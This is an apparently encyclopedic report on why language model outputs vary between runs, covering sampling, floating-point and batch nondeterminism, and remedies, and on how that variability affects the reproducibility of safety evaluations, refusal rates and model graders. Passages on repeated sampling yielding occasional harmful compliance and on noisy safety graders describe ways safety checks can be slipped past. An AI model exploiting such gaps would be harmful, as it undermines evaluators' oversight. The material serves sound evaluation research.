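# Output variability and the reproducibility of AI safety evaluations and incident investigations

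## What varies between runs, and what does reproducible mean?

Output variability is the tendency of an AI model to respond differently to the same input on different occasions. It is routine in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can ask the same question twice and get different answers, even though nothing the user can see has changed. This is mostly harmless in everyday use, and sometimes welcome, but it becomes a problem when someone has to make a factual claim about how a model behaves and others want to check it.

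Much AI safety work consists of such statements. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as helping with an attack or deceiving its user, but its score may change if the test is run again. An audit, usually done by outsiders, checks whether a system or its developer's claims about it hold up. If a rerun contradicts a claim, the auditor has to work out whether the claim is false or the result is due to chance. After harm has occurred, an incident investigation tries to establish what the system did and why, which is harder if nobody can reproduce the behavior.

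### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its input, the context, holds the user's question, the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how the model generates text from this context. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software called a decoder then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

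Each chosen token becomes part of the input for choosing the next, so one different choice near the beginning can change the rest of the response. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns, with given settings, to every possible response to an input. A sampled output is one response drawn from that distribution, and users see only sampled outputs.

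The main setting is temperature, written T. It enters the softmax formula as a divisor of the scores z:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / [sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)]

Suppose a user asks for something hazardous and the model's reply can start with only one of three tokens. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, "Sure" to compliance, and "Why" to a question back to the user. The scores in this example are invented.

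| Opening token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sure | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Why | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 gives 0.665. At T = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, which makes the top-scoring word more likely. The model and the question are the same in both columns, yet the chance of compliance drops by about half. Two runs would open with different words about 49% of the time at T = 1 and about 23% of the time at T = 0.5. A compliance rate therefore means little without the temperature.

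At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software generally picks the most likely token every time, which in the example is "Sorry". A tester who chose T = 0 to get stable results would consistently record no compliance, even though users may never encounter that setting and the model complies in about a quarter of runs at T = 1.

A second setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities sum to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps "Sorry" and "Sure" (together 0.910) and drops "Why", which raises the probability of compliance to 0.269.

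To draw a token, the decoder lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token on which the number lands. At T = 1, "Sorry" covers the line up to 0.665 and "Sure" covers it from there to 0.910, so 0.70 picks "Sure"; at T = 0.5, the same number picks "Sorry". The numbers look random but come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called the sampling seed. The same seed gives the same numbers in the same order, so sampling alone does not make a run unrepeatable. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, context, decoder and seed must produce the same text token by token, as long as equal contexts give equal probabilities. They include a script for trying this on two copies of GPT-2, a small early model.

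### Where variation enters a test

A model can assign slightly different probabilities to possible next tokens when given the same input, because computers round numbers and rounding in a different order gives slightly different results. This numerical nondeterminism can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, even at temperature zero. Exact repeats at that setting gave distinct texts in roughly 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, according to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026).

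Most testers also reach a model through a provider's servers and cannot see what happens there. The provider decides which machines handle a request and which other requests they process alongside it. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services let users set a seed but promise only best-effort reproducibility, since the underlying system can change. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which tests models on problems from the theory of computation, fixed the temperature at zero and kept every prompt template under version control. Its appendix still warns that repeated calls may differ for undocumented reasons on the provider's side, and treats this as a property of deployed systems rather than experimental noise. That is reasonable for studying what customers receive, but less useful for studying what a particular set of weights does.

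Many safety tests now concern agents, which are models that run in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a database and reading the result before deciding on the next step. A run is one complete execution of a model or agent on one task, and a transcript is the record of a run's inputs, reasoning text, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A small difference in an agent's wording can change what it does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries are worded almost identically but return different records, which affects everything the agent does afterwards.

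The tools and their surroundings also vary on their own. Web pages change, databases update, and connections time out. The virtual machine in which an agent works is also part of the test and can fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Those scores are not quite comparable with scores on all 500. All these sources of variation contribute to run-to-run variance, the spread of results when the same test is repeated on the same system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked.

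After a run, a grader, which can be a program or a model, turns the output into a score or a pass/fail verdict. A fixed program that compares answers with a key gives the same verdict on the same transcript every time. A language model's verdicts can vary, so it can pass a borderline transcript on one reading and fail it on the next, changing the score even though the tested model's output is the same.

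Silent changes are the hardest to detect from outside. A provider can update a model, a default setting or the system prompt without changing the product's name. In April 2026, Anthropic described such a case in Claude Code, its coding agent. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. Earlier changes had already caused complaints. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had started investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. An outside tester, with only a handful of runs and without Anthropic's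 full access to the system, would find it much harder to distinguish a real change from noise.

All of this variation occurs with a finished model. Training is a separate and large source of variation. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of a small image-recognition network gave accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. But each training run produces a separate model, and an evaluation or investigation normally concerns only one.

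### Repeatability and replication

Researchers use the terms for checking results inconsistently. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted publications from many fields and found that some use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, while others distinguish them in opposite ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses reproducibility to mean recomputing a result from the same data and code, and replicability to mean finding consistent results with new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, had these two definitions the other way round until it swapped them in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Desai and colleagues mention a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell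 repeatability, replicability and reproducibility apart.

In this report, repeatability means agreement, within a stated margin, when the same team reruns the same test on the same system. Replication means that a different team repeats a test to see whether the conclusion holds. The National Academies define replication more broadly and allow investigators to replicate their own work. We use the narrower definition because having a different team run the test is much of the purpose of an audit.

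The margin allowed between two results matters more for language models than for most software. Even for ordinary computational experiments, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires only that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment. The National Academies ask for consistency given the uncertainty inherent in the system under study. A sampled model has a lot of inherent uncertainty, and a tester who sets the margin only after seeing the second result can make almost any pair of results agree.

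Repeatability also depends on time. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and with repeat measurements "over a short period of time". A rerun through a provider's servers three months later can fail that last condition without anyone noticing, because the system may have changed.

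Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, argues that a second person who runs the same program on the same hardware merely pushes a button, which has little if any value. He is right about deterministic programs, but rerunning a sampled model produces a new sample, which is new evidence about how often a behaviour occurs. Rerunning still won't expose a badly designed test.

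### Text, score, conclusion, computation

Whether a result is reproducible also depends on which part of it must match the original. Gundersen separates the outcome of an experiment (the raw output), the analysis (the figures computed from it) and the interpretation (the conclusion drawn from the figures). He counts an experiment as reproduced if independent investigators reach the same conclusion, even when the outcome and the analysis differ. In a language model test, the outcome is the exact text, the analysis is the score and the interpretation is the conclusion drawn from the score.

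Suppose a developer sends 200 hazardous requests to a model and counts 12 harmful answers, or 6%. An auditor repeats the test and counts 15, or 7.5%. Suppose also that no two answers match word for word. The text was then not reproduced, and the score was reproduced only roughly. If the developer claimed a rate under 10%, both results support the claim. But if a company rule blocks release above 7%, the developer's result allows release and the auditor's blocks it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of a real experiment on how models infer the structure of prompts, reports that conclusions changed when the only difference was which resample was drawn.

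To explain an output, researchers need the model's internal computation, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce on the way to each token. They can often recover it through replay, which means feeding the recorded tokens back through the same model and recomputing its internal state without random sampling. Regeneration, which means getting the model to produce the same output again by itself, is much harder because every random draw has to select the same token as before. An investigator with the weights and a complete record could replay a response that the model might not write again in a million attempts. Without the weights, an investigator can only hope to regenerate the response or get a similar one.

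### Existence claims and rate claims

Reports about model behaviour often don't distinguish between existence claims, which are claims that a model did something once, and rate claims, which are claims that it does so in a stated share of runs. Rate claims are about the event rate, which is the probability that a stated behaviour occurs in one run under stated conditions.

One genuine transcript is enough to prove an existence claim, but the investigator has to show that the record is authentic and complete, that it comes from the named model, and that the grader read it correctly. Failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour do not refute the claim. In the three-token example at T = 1, where the model complies in 24.5% of runs, a set of ten runs would contain no compliance about 6% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the figure would be 29%, and at zero the behaviour would never appear.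 An auditor who fails to reproduce the behaviour in ten tries has learned something about its rate but almost nothing about whether the original event took place.

A rate claim needs a count of runs, a count of events, and the conditions under which they occurred, including the prompts, the temperature and the model version. A single transcript, however striking, cannot support a rate claim, because the model might misbehave in every second run or might have done so once in a hundred thousand. "The model refuses such requests" is also a rate claim, because it means that the model never or almost never complies. No finite number of refusals can prove that a model always refuses, although a single compliant run is enough to disprove it.

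## Why do outputs differ even with randomness switched off?

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software draws no random numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

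### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The exact sum is 1.0043, but BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078125, so any result between them is rounded to one or the other.

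| Order of addition | After the first step | After the second step | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| 0.0016 + 1, then + 0.0027 | 1.0016, stored as 1 | 1.0027, stored as 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers together push the total just past the midpoint of the gap. In the second row, each is rounded away separately. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps and gives the same answer for both orders here. But even in FP32, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders can give totals that differ in the last digits.

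A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. Thinking Machines added just eight numbers, which should cancel to zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

### Why the order changes

Models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. A common explanation for the variation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. In Yuan and colleagues' version, thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

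Thinking Machines calls the explanation incomplete. Its script multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results match to the last bit even though the GPU works in parallel with rounded numbers. Some GPU programs do add results in whatever order they arrive, but the forward pass, the computation that turns a context into token scores, normally doesn't. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to handle whole ones by itself. When several cores do share a sum, the software can combine their parts in a fixed order.

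Outputs can differ because the batch changes. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each operation runs as a kernel, a low-level GPU routine, and the software chooses how the kernel adds numbers based on the shape of the batch. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The first method computes ((a + b) + c) + d and the second computes (a + b) + (c + d), which can round differently.

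The same batch therefore gives the same results every time, but the same request may give different results in a batch of another size. Such a system lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's results stay identical whatever else the server processes with it. Users can't see or control how many other people are using the service, so the variation looks random to them. Hydari and Iqbal add that servers can regroup requests while generating text, so a single answer may pass through many different batches. Servers that run models on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have the same problem as those that use GPUs.

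A fixed batch does not always give fixed results. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt at temperature zero on an NVIDIA H100, with nothing else in the batch, and still got different texts. The cause was the default routine for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, and the variation stopped when they disabled that routine. Running requests one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee repeatability unless the tester has also checked the kernels.

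### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is far ahead of the second. They can change the output when the top two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, therefore picked a different word in each run. In the H100 case, the two texts diverged at the 280th token, when one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5. This difference of 0.125 is the smallest BF16 can record for numbers of that size.

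Once two runs of the same request differ by a token, they rarely match for long again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests one at a time, then repeated the requests on a server under load. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs matched for almost no further tokens before diverging again. Such differences can also change an agent's actions. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries that ask a model to call a software function, and in two of them, changing only the batch shape changed the call.

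Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, turned this mechanism into a formula. Let g be the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, and let Δ be the amount by which that gap shifts from one machine to another. The token can flip only if the shift is larger than the gap, and only if it goes in the right direction, which happens half the time:

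p(flip at one token) = ½ × P(g < |Δ|)

p(texts differ after L tokens) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

In their data, about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, which makes the leading token roughly 10% likelier than the runner-up. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. With a constant of proportionality of 0.1, a round figure near the middle of their measured range, and their median BF16 shift between GPU types of 0.063, the chance of a flip is about 0.3% per token. At that rate, about 27% of 100-token answers and 96% of 1,000-token answers would differ. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so they have little chance of producing exactly the same text twice. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that gaps and shifts are independent, but its predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of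 the measured rates.

Extra precision also can't eliminate flips, because their number is proportional to the size of the shift. Making the shift ten times smaller leaves about a tenth as many flips, and only a shift of exactly zero leaves none.

### GPU type, GPU count and expert routing

The order of addition can depend on the GPU as well as the batch size, because libraries select different kernels for different GPUs. The specialised matrix units in NVIDIA's chips also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. When a model is too big or too slow for one GPU, engineers split its matrices across several, and combining the partial results changes the order of addition again.

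Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect with four small open models. They tested the models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The biggest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations.

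The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst results. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, that gap must be at least 17.5 points, or more than five of the 30 problems. The reported difference of 9,000 tokens in output length is also a standard deviation, calculated for each problem and then averaged. For the two models without a reasoning phase, the standard deviations were under 2 points for accuracy and at most about 210 tokens for length, but their answers also had a much lower length limit.

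A larger test makes the overall score more stable, but individual answers still vary. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed between at least some of the 12 configurations in BF16, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. This may be acceptable to an evaluator who needs a stable average on a large benchmark, but not to an investigator who needs to reproduce a particular answer. A model used as a grader can also change its verdicts in this way, even at temperature zero.

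Yuan and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.7, averaging repeated runs in each of six configurations, and they attribute most of the remaining spread to numerical precision. Their AIME'24 results don't clearly support that. With 64 runs per configuration, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, whereas rounding errors should produce more spread in BF16. They attribute this to the small number of problems, and ordinary sampling noise probably explains much of it.

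Cooper and colleagues compared three GPU types (A100, L40S and H100) using three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. They also found that the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight receive different inputs. This alone produced differences in up to 37.6% of cases that otherwise had none, and these looked just like hardware variation until they held the date constant.

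Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component routes each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this routing can be deterministic, with the same input in the same batch always going to the same experts. In a live service, however, it can be affected by the other requests in the batch and by how work is balanced among experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token through a different set of weights, which changes the result far more than the original error. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, is a mixture of experts, and its answers became identical once its kernels were batch-invariant. This suggests that routing mainly amplifies differences that begin elsewhere.

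### Variation in the probabilities themselves

Comparing texts misses any rounding difference that doesn't change a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities instead. They put ten test questions into batches with other questions, ran each configuration 50 times, and compared the probabilities up to the point where any of the texts first diverged. The main tests covered four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei.

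About 90% of the tracked probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and around 1% moved by as much as 5 points. The large movements occurred where a token's probability lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula, in which a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. At p = 0.5 that is 0.25δ, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01δ, or 25 times less. The scores were equally noisy in both cases. In a safety test, a prompt the model is almost certain to refuse will therefore get the same treatment on nearly any server, while a borderline prompt is the most likely to be treated differently from one server to another.

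The pattern was similar across all four GPUs, the four main models, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mostly because some write longer answers or more often give their top tokens nearly equal probabilities. They also suggest that a tester could estimate the risk from a single run by looking for these near-ties, which would take much less computation than repeating the test. That is plausible, but they tested only single GPUs, BF16 and English exam questions, and no model near the size of the leading commercial systems.

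The evidence on batch size is mixed, so testers can't assume that either larger or smaller batches give more stable outputs. Fu and colleagues compared batch sizes between 2 and 16 requests and found more variation in the larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared sizes between 8 and 32 while varying the number of GPUs, and found more variation in the smaller ones.

### Remedies and their costs

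The most direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant, because its sums grow with the length of the text and often need splitting. Thinking Machines keeps the size of the pieces constant, so a sum over 1,000 entries always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

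vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have adopted this approach. Gond and colleagues object that every user pays for it. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When just one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Better engineering may remove much of this penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, though this is the developer's claim about its own software.

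LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues propose, lets the server generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens, typically 32 to 64, with its ordinary fast kernels.
2. The same model recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed shape, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user.
4. If they don't, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

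More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need a repeatable answer can skip the check.

Other systems use existing kernels and keep the shape of the computation constant. *CoRun* (2026) pads its batches to a fixed shape, because most existing kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the shape stays the same. It also processes each prompt separately, and Qi and colleagues found that their own version of this method took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their alternative, BlockLock, gives the protected request a fixed position in the batch and processes prompts together. One version added less than 1% to the response time of standard batching in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

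None of this guarantees the same result on different hardware. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) get results that match bit for bit across different numbers of GPUs. Their kernels add partial results using the same tree however many GPUs share a layer.

Yuan and colleagues recommend higher precision to reduce output differences between GPU types. Full FP32 cut the share of MATH500 problems with diverging outputs from over 90% to 2.2%, but it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. Higher precision makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out, because the order of addition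 still varies.

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, also calculates in FP32 but fixes the order of operations. It avoids the specialised matrix units and uses only basic instructions whose rounding follows a published standard. The model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave bit-identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. Attention still used the standard kernels, and this changed the model's output on one problem in one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The tests used single NVIDIA GPUs and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

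| Remedy | What can change without altering the output | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size and the other requests | GPU type, GPU count and software |
| LLM-42 | Batch size and the other requests | GPU type and software |
| BlockLock | The content and length of the other requests | Hardware, software, precision and batch size |
| FP32 or LayerCast | Nothing is certain, but most changes have no effect | No condition gives a guarantee |
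| ReproFuse | GPU type (A100, L40S or H100), except for rare effects of attention | Software and model settings |

These methods make future outputs repeatable, but they can't be relied on to reproduce an answer that an ordinary server has already given, because the repeatable mode may add numbers in a different order from the one the server used. They also still give the tester only a single answer, and whether a tester should want a repeatable answer depends on the claim being tested.

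### Controls on hosted services

An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers can't install these remedies and can change only the settings the company offers. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for its chat models in November 2023. Responses also came with a "system fingerprint", a code identifying the configuration of the servers that run the model. Such services offer only best-effort reproducibility.

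A seed can't do more than that, because it fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, "Sorry" covered the line from 0 to 0.665. Suppose a different batch moves the boundary to 0.660. If the seed produces 0.662, the model picks "Sorry" in one run and "Sure" in the other, so it refuses once and complies once with the same seed. The server also has to tie the random numbers to the request rather than to its position in the batch, as *CoRun* does.

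The fingerprint is more useful as a warning that the system has changed. If it differs between two tests, a difference in their results may have nothing to do with chance. The batches may still have been different even if the fingerprint stayed the same.

Some models don't let users set the temperature. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1. A test protocol that requires temperature zero can't run on such a model, so evaluators have to work with sampled outputs. Providers can add or withdraw these controls with each new model, so a protocol that worked on one version may fail on the next. Where a service returns token probabilities, evaluators can at least look for near ties between the most probable tokens, where a rerun is most likely to diverge.

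## How much do safety results change from run to run?

A difference in a model's wording matters to a safety test only if it changes the verdict. Individual verdicts often change when a test is repeated, especially on borderline prompts and tasks, but averages over hundreds of prompts usually move by a few percentage points at most. Much of the evidence comes from small open models, and some of the variation comes from the grader rather than the model under test.

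### Refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. It answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five sampling seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses, and Larsen calls these changes decision flips.

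A flip rate treats a prompt with one odd answer in 20 the same as a prompt with an even split. Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) distinguishes them:

SSI = (runs with the prompt's most common label) / (all runs of the prompt)

One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The most common label applied to 9 of the 20 responses, so the request's index is 0.45. A prompt that always gets the same label scores 1. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if it scores below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

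The 20 runs vary both seed and temperature, so a tester who keeps to one temperature should see fewer flips. Larsen also calculated the index separately for each temperature, over the five seeds. Averaged over the four models, it fell from 0.977 at temperature zero to 0.942 at temperature 1, which means that the share of responses departing from their prompt's usual label rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. The index stays high because most prompts never change label. The share of prompts with at least one flip rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Every extra run is another chance for a different label, so a flip rate over five runs isn't comparable with one over 20.

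Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Of the 112 that Larsen identified by keyword, 89.3% scored below 0.8, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore concerns whether a model will reproduce protected text, a question that safety training may not settle clearly.

Some of the flips come from the grader. To estimate how many, Larsen looked at prompts for which a model gave identical text with all five seeds at temperature zero. Any change of label on these prompts must come from the grader. For Llama, the grader gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts. For Qwen 2.5, it did so on 9 of 154, or 5.8%, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the grader.

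The true number could be much higher. If the grader were equally noisy on all 876 prompts, it would give mixed labels on about 51 for Qwen, but only one or two for Llama, which had about 45 flips. The estimate is rough because prompts that produce identical answers may be unusually easy or hard to grade. Still, it suggests that grader noise could explain over half of one model's flips at temperature zero and almost none of another's. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it noisier.

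The flip rate also depends on the grader and the labels. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the grader raised Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 27.3% to 32%. Many flips are between refusal and partial compliance, and when Larsen merged these two labels, the average flip rate over 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So about one prompt in nine got full compliance in some runs but not others. This is the most relevant figure for a claim about full compliance, though it still includes some grader noise.

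Flips also partly cancel out in an average. If 100 of the 876 prompts were coin tosses and the rest never changed, the overall score would typically move by only about 0.6 percentage points between runs. Scores on smaller tests vary more. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, using 100 requests of each kind. Rerunning a condition changed that difference by 1 to 6 percentage points.

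### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger ones are equally unstable. Evidence suggests that stability depends on the model and the request. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, gave six leading models of the time a scenario in which an insider asks for financial advice that would break insider-trading laws. The Claude and GPT models refused almost every time at every temperature. DeepSeek's rate of violations rose from about 3% at temperature zero to about 50% at 0.5, and Qwen's from about 3% to 25%. Mistral's started high and fell as the temperature rose. Even at temperature zero, results varied by 3–10% between runs.

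A single scenario can't show how stable a model is in general. A larger model that is almost certain to refuse one request may still be unstable on others.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test, on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. It screened six models with one sample per prompt, then took four samples for each harmless prompt that a model had refused. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 13.6% of these prompts produced a mix of refusals and compliance, so most refusals held. The design misses prompts that a model answered in the first sample but might refuse in another, so these figures are not flip rates for the whole set.

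The same work distinguishes refusals that the model writes from those that come from a provider's input classifier or output filter. On a hosted service, the refusal rate can therefore change even if the model doesn't.

A model that refuses almost every harmful query in a single run can still comply occasionally when the queries are repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful queries. With one greedy response per query, every model except the small Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of them, or about five queries. With 10,000 samples per query at temperature 1, the number of queries with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high.

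Such large samples also magnify the effect of grader errors. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries with 10,000 safe answers each would have at least one false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the choice of grader can matter with far fewer samples. In its experiment, 50 unmodified harmful requests were sent 100 times each, and a request counted as a success for the attacker if the grader marked any answer as a success. The success rate was 100% with one grader, 80% with another and 50% with a third. Some of the outputs were incoherent text that contained words related to the request.

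### Graders

Tamba (2026, *Necessary but Not Sufficient*) examined the grader in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool implements the institute's evaluation guides and was publicly released in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba found that aisev calls its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1. On items near the line between pass and fail, verdicts disagreed in up to about 50% of 20 identical runs, which is about as much as a two-way verdict can vary.

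Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba also tried greedy decoding, setting top-k to 1 so that the decoder could choose only the most likely token. One or two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict, which numerical nondeterminism on the provider's servers could explain. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so testers who use them as graders can't reduce flips this way.

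The study included 690 calls to models from two providers, but seven items are too few to estimate how common the problem is. All seven were also borderline, and an ordinary test may contain few or many such items. The study does show that a missing setting in widely available software can leave some pass/fail verdicts to chance, and that a user who runs the test once would not notice.

Graders also varied more at higher temperatures in other tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier research in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation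 of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

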